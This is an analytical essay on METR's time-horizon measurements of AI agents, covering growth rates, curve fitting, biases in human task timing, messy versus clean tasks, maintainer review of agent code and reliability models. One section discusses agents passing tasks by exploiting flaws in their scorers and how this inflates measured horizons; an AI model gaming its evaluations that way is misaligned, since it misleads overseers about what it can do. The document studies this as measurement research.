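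Time horizons grew faster in 2025, but without a very large jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought there were fairly good arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. The expansion happened, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically.

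If reinforcement learning is the cause, the fast pace should eventually end. A company that raises the share of training computation it spends on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, a fiftyfold increase, can't do that again without a much larger total computing budget. So it was reasonable to expect a return to something like the old seven-month doubling time in 2026. The November estimate shows no sign of this slowdown, so either companies still had room to expand reinforcement learning or something else was now driving the fast pace.

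That something else could be AI itself. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interval for this speedup is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

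Even if METR is right, this can't explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024, because the baseline includes that period. It might explain a further acceleration in 2026. If the pace of horizon growth had also doubled, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.3 months to a little over two, which is at the edge of the November interval. The measured horizons therefore don't show a doubling of pace, but they don't rule one out. METR's assessment also covered only one company.

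The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning produced most of the change in 2024 and 2025 and the revised suite made it look somewhat larger. It is still unclear why growth has stayed fast in 2026.

### Exponential or superexponential?

The trend discussed so far may not be a straight line. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the TH1.1 results with a model that psychologists developed for exams. The model estimates each task's difficulty and each AI's ability together. Moss then fitted four shapes to the growth of ability over time. A straight line means horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic curve bends upwards, meaning growth is superexponential and each doubling takes less time than the one before. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

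With the straight line, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own estimate. But all four shapes fitted the data about equally well. They agree about the past and disagree about the future, as Moss's average dates for reaching two very long horizons show (95% intervals in brackets):

| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
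| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either. Moss chose 125 years as a possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder.

Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon (1,500 months) takes about 10.6 doublings. On the straight line, where each doubling takes 4.3 months, that is nearly four years. On the quadratic curve, where the doublings average 2.4 months, it is about two years. The two projections differ by ten months on when the first horizon is reached and by two and a half years on the second, and the gap keeps widening for longer horizons. Better measurement of today's horizons would help little, because the projections disagree about how future doublings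 compare with past ones. The November interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months is consistent with both.

Moss also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date was almost the same as the one in Moss's starting assumptions, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that the results go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the earlier models and again found little difference between the four shapes. The longer record has a kink that no single smooth curve follows well. With the power law, Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential, but the saturating curve fitted just as well, so the power-law result is weak evidence against an eventual slowdown. Extrapolations to very long tasks rely mainly on prior beliefs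 about whether progress will get easier or harder.

One argument for superexponential growth comes from comparing agents with people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a horizon at a fixed 50% success rate probably understates progress, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. An agent that fails most month-long projects might still match a human expert. The figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, is instead the task length at which the agent's success rate drops below the human rate.

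That number is too sensitive to take literally, because when two curves fall at nearly the same rate, a small change in either one moves their crossing point a lot. Using stronger human testers moved the predicted date of human-level performance from early to late 2026. But it is still true that if agents ever match people at every length of task, their horizon relative to people becomes infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach.

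### Other kinds of work

The rates above apply mainly to software. In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons in other domains, including mathematics contests, operating a computer by sight and self-driving. The longest horizon was more than 100 times the shortest. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, which is annual growth of about 28-fold in the fastest domain and about 60% in the slowest. Horizons were growing in every domain it studied, but the software rate is a poor guide to when agents will manage long tasks in other domains.

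People often cite this comparison as confirmation that the software trend is real. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that the other benchmarks share many of METR's weaknesses: annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard to do well on all of them. Shared errors don't cancel out, so similar trends across these benchmarks are weaker evidence than similar trends from independent measurements would be. The shared weaknesses don't explain as well why the rates differ so widely.

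More recent figures from inside OpenAI suggest that growth on everyday research work may be slower still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The figures cover only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

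## Does the choice of tasks and human testers distort the picture?

The gap between OpenAI's internal figures and METR's trend could arise because METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work, or because the people METR timed are unlike ordinary workers. Critics have argued both. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argues that the study's errors compound so badly that nobody can draw a meaningful conclusion from it. *How to game the METR plot* is less critical, welcoming the switch from accuracy to task length but objecting that people base investments and forecasts on a handful of tasks. That same month, one of the original study's main authors responded to critics in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, conceding many of the objections but standing by the long-run growth rate.

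An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so most of these objections affect the estimated length of the horizons more than their growth rate. The main exception is the objection about the lengths of the longest tasks, which affects the faster growth since 2024, the part of the trend that forecasters care about most.

### Tasks that a program can score

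A program scores every task in the original suite, which excludes work that takes human judgement to assess. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks also differ from ordinary work in that no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake seldom causes failure, and the environment changes little unless the agent acts. These differences probably make the time horizons longer than they would be for typical work.

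Automatic scoring also makes a task easy to train on, because the program that checks the answer can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. METR admits that to write automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, it would have to build more realistic training settings than the AI companies have. Such training could affect the growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. If companies train more and more on problems with checkable answers, horizons on those problems will grow faster than the ability to do other work. The improvement would be real, but a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

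METR's choice of tasks could have a similar effect. It mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Leaving out tasks that models already do makes today's horizons look shorter, and leaving out tasks that will stay out of reach makes future horizons look longer. Together these omissions would exaggerate how fast horizons grow, though nobody has measured by how much.

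METR has since added tasks that people grade. In the November 2026 update, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. That is much worse than you would expect from the same models' coding horizons.

Even among software tasks, length may not always predict difficulty for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and METR's author doesn't know why the correlation is missing. On METR's tasks, however, Nguyen and Fithian find that human time is a good predictor of difficulty for AI overall.

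### Few long tasks, with guessed lengths

During 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. One of the essay's commenters suggested a way to estimate roughly how much each task counts. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, an agent's horizon is about the length of the longest task it would solve if all its successes were on the shortest tasks. Going from one hour to four is two doublings, so solving one more of the 14 tasks lengthens the horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. At one doubling every seven months, that looks like a month of progress.

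The essay's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, which lowered the fitted curve. Those tasks were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic avoided training on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, the estimate partly reflects Anthropic's training policy.

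METR doesn't defend the precision of single estimates. A METR author says they have no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The objection is a fair criticism of the chart, but it overstates the problem because the models share much of the error.

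The guessed task lengths are more worrying because they are concentrated among the long tasks, which determine the time horizons of the newest models. In METR's revised suite, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, one fewer than in the original. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian report that an expert set the length of 29% of tasks because METR had no valid human times.

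METR argues that such errors have little effect on the long-run trend because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But it also reports a warning from the author's colleague Tom Cunningham that if the guesses for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025.

Simple arithmetic shows that both points are right. The time horizon doubled about 13.2 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Suppose METR overestimated how long the longest tasks take, so that the horizon of Opus 4.5 should be half as long. That removes one doubling and lengthens the average doubling time by only 8%. But over the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the same correction leaves 1.4 doublings instead of 2.4. The doubling time rises from 113 days to 193, almost exactly the long-run figure of 196, so the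 speed-up disappears.

That would happen only if the guesses erred in the same direction and the error didn't affect tasks of about an hour. There is no evidence that they do, and if METR guessed too low, growth was even faster than it seemed. But an error of a factor of two is plausible, given how far off Barry found individual guesses could be.

Measuring the longest tasks properly would be expensive. METR paid its HCAST testers $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses, according to Witkin. At those rates, one attempt at a 200-hour task, the longest in the November 2026 suite, would cost $10,000 to $20,000. About half of the original attempts failed, so METR would have to pay for about two attempts to get one usable completion time.

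### Whom METR timed, and how

HCAST had 140 testers, who typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. METR found most of them through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that the sample is far too small and biased to represent software engineers, let alone "humans". Witkin also objects to paying testers by the hour, because slower testers earned more.

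METR did offer bonuses, and nobody has shown that testers actually lingered on tasks. A tester who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time everyone took, and the fastest tester got a further bonus of the full rate times that average. Suppose a task takes two hours on average and has three equally good testers on $80 an hour. The speed bonus is $160, so a one-in-three chance of it is worth about $53, while lingering for another hour pays $80. Witkin's argument therefore works for a tester with nothing else to do, but not for one who could spend that hour on another paid task, earning the same rate with a new chance of a bonus.

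There is direct evidence that the human testers lacked context. When METR gave contractors some real issues from its own codebase, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintain it. Measured by the maintainers' speed, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would be between 18 minutes and about an hour.

The right standard depends on the question. An agent is also new to the code, so timing newcomers is a fair way to compare ability. An employer who wants to replace a maintainer should use the maintainer's time. For a forecaster, an error of this kind means the horizon will reach a given length later than predicted, but will still reach it. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so the delay is 10 to 18 months if horizons double every 4.3 months.

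METR's staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes short tasks look longer than they are. If the recorded lengths of short tasks are inflated by a larger proportion than those of long tasks, the length of task that models can complete will appear to have doubled fewer times than it really did.

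Other choices made the recorded times too short. Kwa and colleagues stopped people after eight hours and counted only successful attempts, so slower workers dropped out of the data. METR says it ignored failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Treating a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would lengthen the estimated task times and, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found, the horizons too.

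The direction of each bias is as follows. Anything that lengthens the recorded times also lengthens the horizons.

| METR's choice | Recorded task lengths | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Timing people new to the code | Too long compared with experienced staff | Too fast if familiarity helps more on long tasks |
| Paying by the hour | Too long if testers lingered | Too fast if they lingered more on long tasks |
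| Counting time spent on instructions | Too long, mainly for short tasks | Too slow |
| Dropping failed attempts | Too short, probably more so for long tasks | Too slow |
| Giving harder tasks to stronger testers, if it did | Too short for long tasks | Too slow |
| Using the geometric mean | About 20% shorter than with an ordinary average | Little effect |

Witkin anticipates the objection that a constant error would not change the growth rate, and replies that the error is probably not constant. More expert testers might finish long tasks much faster, but they have little room to improve on short ones. This is the strongest argument in the essay, but its effect can be bounded. Suppose the shortest tasks are timed correctly and the times for tasks of about five hours are 5 to 18 times too long. The 13.2 doublings since GPT-2 then fall to between 9 and 11, and the long-run doubling time lengthens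 from 6.4 months to between 8 and 9.5. That would be a serious correction, but horizons would still more than double every year. This estimate also ignores the biases in the table that work in the other direction. Witkin is right that the errors are uneven, but wrong to conclude that the data are worthless.

Measuring new human completion times would settle more of this than further argument. One reader of the essay suggested that Witkin predict how much faster testers would be if they were chosen and paid differently, so that METR or another group could test the prediction.

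### Training towards the suite

A company could lengthen its models' measured time horizon by training them on tasks like METR's. The HCAST paper describes the topic of every task, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that most tasks that take 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate similar problems or buy them from a data vendor. The essay doesn't claim that any company has trained its models to do well on METR's chart. OpenAI has openly targeted both skills for its Codex coding models, but it has commercial reasons to do so. Still, if companies are working on the kinds of tasks METR uses, horizons on those tasks will grow faster than horizons on neglected kinds of work, even if no company is trying to raise its score.

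Models may also have memorised answers, which would make their success on those tasks meaningless. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 task families that Witkin matched to those in the time-horizon study, 11 contained tasks with public solutions and another ten contained tasks that were public without their solutions. The share of tasks could be quite different from the share of families. The effect is probably small for most models, since their horizons changed little when Barry removed the public tasks, although Barry may not have removed the same ones. Memorisation would raise the growth rate only if newer models had memorised more.

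*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the exponential trend may come from the logistic curve itself. It shows that a model's overall accuracy, together with the task lengths and a fixed steepness, is enough to reproduce the trend without knowing which tasks the model solved. This is a good reason not to treat horizons and accuracy as independent evidence, but it doesn't make the trend an artefact, because release dates play no part in fitting the curve. As one commenter replied, solving one more task keeps a model on the trend only if it happens at the right time. Another commenter, who works at METR, replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still got exponential growth. The objection barely changes either the level of the trend or its growth rate.

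### Successes that exploit the scorer

An agent can also pass a task by exploiting a flaw in its scorer. Each such success that reviewers miss lengthens the agent's measured time horizon. These misses could also exaggerate how fast horizons are growing, because finding flaws takes skill and newer models are more skilled.

METR's January 2026 revision fixed or dropped tasks that were easy to cheat on. If cheating had inflated the newest models' horizons, they should have fallen, but those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. This is only weak evidence that cheating had mattered little, because the tasks METR added at the same time could have hidden a fall. The result may also not hold for the much longer tasks added since, where a reviewer has far more of the agent's work to check.

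## Does success on clean tasks carry over to messy ones?

Success on clean tasks carries over only partly to messy ones. Agents do worse on messy tasks than on clean tasks that take people just as long. Whether they are also improving more slowly on messy tasks matters more to a forecaster, but is much less certain.

A clean task is self-contained, with a clear goal and a quick check of success, while a messy task has unclear goals, hidden context, other people involved, or feedback that is slow or expensive to get. Most jobs include many messy tasks, and METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work.

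### Counting the ways a task is messy

METR's original time-horizon paper scores a task's messiness by counting how many of 16 factors it has. Some are features of ordinary work that METR's tasks mostly lack, such as scarce resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Others concern the goal and the feedback. For example, the instructions may not explain how the result will be scored, or the agent may have no way to check its own answer.

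The researchers scored the suite's longer tasks, which come from HCAST and RE-Bench, for messiness. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on the messier HCAST tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain. If this trend continued, the success rate on a research paper, which has 6 to 12 more factors than the average task, would be roughly 47 to 96 points lower. An agent with a 50% chance of success on an average task of the same length would have almost no chance of writing a good paper. The trend can't hold that far out, since it soon gives success rates below zero, but it's a reason not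 to assume that a time horizon applies to research in general.

METR also found that progress followed similar trends on the messier and less messy tasks. *The length of horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls these results very weak evidence that clean benchmarks are seriously misleading. They are also weak evidence that such benchmarks are reliable, because even the messiest task had only half of the messiness factors.

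It has been hard to find out what else makes a task unexpectedly difficult for AI. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, also on LessWrong, compared the success of four models from late 2025 and early 2026 on each task with the success their fitted curves predicted. The author had picked three factors in advance as the most likely explanations, but the first results looked unpromising. Without a working explanation, nobody can adjust a horizon measured on clean software tasks to fit other kinds of work.

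### Tests against human review

Messy tasks differ from clean ones in many ways, so it helps to keep the task the same and change only how the result is judged. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent couldn't see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

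Its code passed all of those tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. That is close to the 45% that METR's curve predicts for a 1.3-hour task, given a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8. So when a program did the scoring, these real tasks were about as hard as METR's usual ones.

METR's staff then read one of the agent's attempts at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could accept the code without substantial further work. None of the 15 was good enough, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one got the main function wrong in a way the tests hadn't caught.

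The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the four drafts that passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a typical task. So a draft that counts as a failure may still save someone a lot of work. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR gave the agent only basic tools.

This study had two weaknesses. METR's own staff reviewed the code, and they knew an AI had written it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) fixed both. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent tries to fix each problem and succeeds if its code passes automatic tests.

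METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the problems. 265 of the changes had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them which changes were written by people and which by models.

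The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so reviewers differ over details. METR allows for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, the agents passed the tests on 56% of the problems, while the maintainers accepted their changes on about 21%. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to a little over 30%, which is 24 percentage points below the pass rate. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

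The agents scored only about half as well as they had on the tests, even when METR allowed for maintainers being fussy about style. It counted a change as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met.

The comparison with human developers isn't equal, though, because the agents had a single attempt, while developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the rejection rate may be quite different today.

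The trend matters more to a forecaster. The agents' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. METR rightly treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that were the best available on release. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

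Measuring the trend in percentage points can also mislead. The oldest model passed the tests on 32% of the problems and the newest on 66%. Suppose maintainers had accepted half of the passing changes from every model. The accepted share would have risen from 16% to 33%, and the gap between the two rates would have widened by 17 points, even though a passing change was just as likely to be acceptable as before. A widening gap of this sort doesn't show that agents are falling behind on quality.

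### Tasks that call for judgement

The maintainers could at least compare each change with a reported problem and a working program. Some research work has nothing comparable to check against. Kinniment and colleagues included judgement tasks of this kind in November 2026, such as designing tests for AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America reports that the models fell short of human performance at scoring arguments. METR (2026) had also used a collection of rated conceptual arguments when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release, along with a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Results in the contest can be measured directly, but a model's scores for arguments can only be right or wrong relative to what human raters thought. If the raters disagree, as the maintainers did over code, even a very good judge will score well below 100%, so the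 models' results mean little without the human score for comparison.

The results on designing tests seem to contradict each other. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, yet METR describes the performance of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Most likely, the bar is set below usefulness, so a design can be competent enough to pass without being one a researcher would choose to build.

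If so, a count of useful designs would be zero in both years despite a real improvement. A forecaster using only the count would conclude that agents had made no progress, while one using only the rating might conclude that they were nearly good enough. Neither measure gives a doubling time. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be a large or a small step, and the next step, to designs that researchers want, could take much longer.

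Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### A constant lag or a separate ability?

These results could mean that agents are behind on messy tasks by a roughly constant factor. If the time horizon on messy tasks is always 1/32 of the horizon on clean ones, it will take five doublings to reach today's clean horizon, or 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The results could also mean that messy work depends on a separate ability that training on checkable tasks does little to build. The messy horizon would then grow more slowly than the clean one, or level off.

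The table shows how much this matters, starting from a clean horizon of 40 hours and a messy horizon of 1.25 hours. The last column assumes that the messy horizon doubles every seven months. All three numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a messy horizon well enough to supply real ones.

| Months from now | Clean horizon | Messy horizon, constant lag | Messy horizon, slower growth |
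|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 1.25 hours | 1.25 hours |
| 12 | 400 hours | 13 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 4,100 hours | 130 hours | 13 hours |
| 36 | 41,000 hours | 1,300 hours | 44 hours |

If agents' performance on messy tasks trails their performance on clean ones by a constant time, then in just over two years they could handle messy projects of a working month (about 167 hours). If performance on messy tasks grows more slowly, that would take just over four years. A forecaster who extrapolates from clean tasks and allows for a fixed delay is assuming that both grow at the same rate, often without saying so.

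Several results favour a constant lag. METR found similar trends on messier and less messy tasks. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by sight were growing about as fast as the much longer ones for software and reasoning. At one doubling every four months, the computer-use horizons were about two years behind. Self-driving was an exception and was improving much more slowly.

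The maintainers' reviews also show agents improving first at passing tests and then at code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many changes that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. In 2025 METR had already noticed agents making decent but incomplete progress on documentation and similar goals, and suggested that they might be improving on these at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

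The main argument for treating performance on messy tasks as a separate ability is based on how companies train models. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems produced much of the recent growth in time horizons, there is no strong reason to expect the same growth on tasks where that training is hard to apply. For example, a program can't easily score a choice of research direction, because the result may take months to arrive and may still be ambiguous. Naam calculates that the gap between benchmark extrapolations and the work agents do inside AI companies is widening, as we would expect if the abilities are separate.

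Companies might work around this problem by having AI models judge the work and supply the reward. METR points out that if such judges work well on qualitative tasks, the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. But the same kind of judge may also be used to evaluate the agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly score the intermediate steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. If the training and evaluation scores rely on the same mistaken idea of progress, agents will appear to improve at messy work when they have only learned to get higher scores.

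"Messy" probably covers both cases. Missing documentation and ignored conventions look like a lag, because a reviewer can describe the fault in a sentence and newer models commit it less often. Deciding which experiment or test is worth doing is more likely to be a separate ability. Opus 5.5's better designs suggest that this ability can improve too, but one change of rating isn't enough to tell how fast it is improving.

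### What would tell them apart

The most direct test is to compare doubling times between tasks that are easy to check and equally long tasks that are hard to check. Lower success on the hard-to-check tasks would fit both readings. Similar doubling times over several years would favour a constant lag, provided the hard-to-check tasks were messy enough to resemble real work and people graded them without knowing which model had done them.

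A single year of results could easily leave the question open. In the table, the two messy horizons differ by a factor of three after a year, and even on clean tasks, the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. After two years the horizons differ by a factor of more than nine, which would be hard to miss.

A second test is to let agents revise their rejected changes. METR suggests comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change, including review and correction. If one round of comments got most rejected changes accepted, the problem would mainly have been that the agents didn't know what the maintainers wanted. If the agents kept making new mistakes of the same kind, or needed a person to identify every fault, better instructions wouldn't be enough.

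AI companies could run a third test. They could have experts grade a model's work on judgement tasks before and after a large round of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If the model's coding horizon rose several-fold and the expert grades barely moved, that would be strong evidence that judgement is a separate ability. This test would also isolate the effect of reinforcement learning better than comparing successive public models, which differ in many other ways.

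## How reliable must an agent be before it can replace a worker?

The success rate an agent needs varies by job. An agent can take over a task once its mistakes cost less than the labour it saves. That depends on how often it fails, what a mistake costs and how cheaply someone can spot one. A 50% time horizon is a fair guide to what an employer can delegate if a quick test shows whether the agent succeeded, but it greatly overstates what they can delegate if mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

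### What a cheap check is worth

Suppose a task takes a worker two hours at $80 an hour, which costs the employer $160. An agent with a two-hour horizon attempts it for $5 and succeeds half the time. When it fails, the worker does the task from scratch. If a reliable check takes the worker three minutes ($4), the average cost is $5 plus $4 plus half of $160, which is $89. The employer saves an average of $71 per task, even though the agent fails half the time.

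If the only reliable check is an hour of careful reading, the average cost rises to $165, and the worker might as well have done the task alone. If nobody checks and each mistake costs $1,000 to fix, the average cost is $505. The table also includes an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

| Arrangement | Agent succeeds 50% of the time | Agent succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does the task alone | $160 | $160 |
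| Agent, then a three-minute check | $89 | $25 |
| Agent, then an hour's review | $165 | $101 |
| Agent, no check, mistakes cost $1,000 | $505 | $105 |
| Agent, no check, mistakes cost $10,000 | $5,005 | $1,005 |

The weaker agent with a cheap check saves more than the stronger agent whose work takes an hour to review.

Without any check on its work, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 1 − (V − c)/L, where V is the cost of the labour, c the cost of an attempt and L the cost of a mistake. This break-even rate is 84.5% if a mistake costs $1,000 and about 98.5% if it costs $10,000. The formula assumes that the worker never makes mistakes. If the worker makes the same costly mistake 2% of the time, the break-even rate is 2 percentage points lower.

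When checking is cheap, the agent can also try again after a failure. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, one retry would cut the average cost from $89 to about $54, and further retries would lower it more. Retries help much less in practice. GPT-5, for example, always failed at about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon and had mixed results on another third. If an agent like this succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a retry after a failure works only one time in six, because most failures come from tasks it can't do at all. One retry then cuts the average cost to $80 and a second cuts it to $77, but a third costs slightly more than it saves. If each check takes an hour, even the first retry costs more than it saves.

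### Ord's half-life model

An employer who needs 90% or 99% success has to give the agent shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on how quickly success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive substance does:

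S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all go right, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes.

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives

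t = h · log₂(1/p)

If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32h, the 90% horizon 0.15h and the 99% horizon 0.014h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. Requiring 99.9% reliability would cut that by another factor of ten, to about one minute.

The model fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. It fitted METR's human testers less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. A mixture of stronger and weaker testers could also produce this pattern.

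### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival that allows the risk to change over time:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ (kappa) is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the risk of failure seems to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The value for people was about 0.37.

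This led Ord to change his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. If the risk of failure falls during a task, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. This is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability, because they can delegate only short tasks. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

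| Required success | Constant risk | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 2 minutes 18 seconds |

The data can't show which curve is right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and METR's curve for another seven, yet Ord reports that the two curves' 99% horizons differ twentyfold. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks, but METR's revised suite has only 228.

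Averaging over easy and hard tasks can also make the risk appear to fall in these curves when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's average success rate is then 58% on two-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one half-life, a 58% rate at two hours would mean 34% at four hours and 12% at eight. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

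Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success curve like METR's or Hamilton's, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk of failure that rises within every task. Differences in difficulty between tasks could hide the rise.

Running the same task several times can help show whether an agent's risk of failure per hour is constant. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice in a row at a four-hour task 36% of the time, as often as it succeeds once at an eight-hour task. The rates match because the example assumes a constant risk per hour, so eight hours of work carry the same total risk either way. If the later hours of a task were riskier, the two short runs would both succeed more often than the long one, and if the later hours were safer, they would do so less often.

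Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no AI model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the original data, comparisons between runs from different batches suggested a rising risk. In the revised data, three of the five models with enough runs in separate batches showed the same result, but none of the ten strongest did when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. Guessed task lengths might therefore explain some of the apparent rise.

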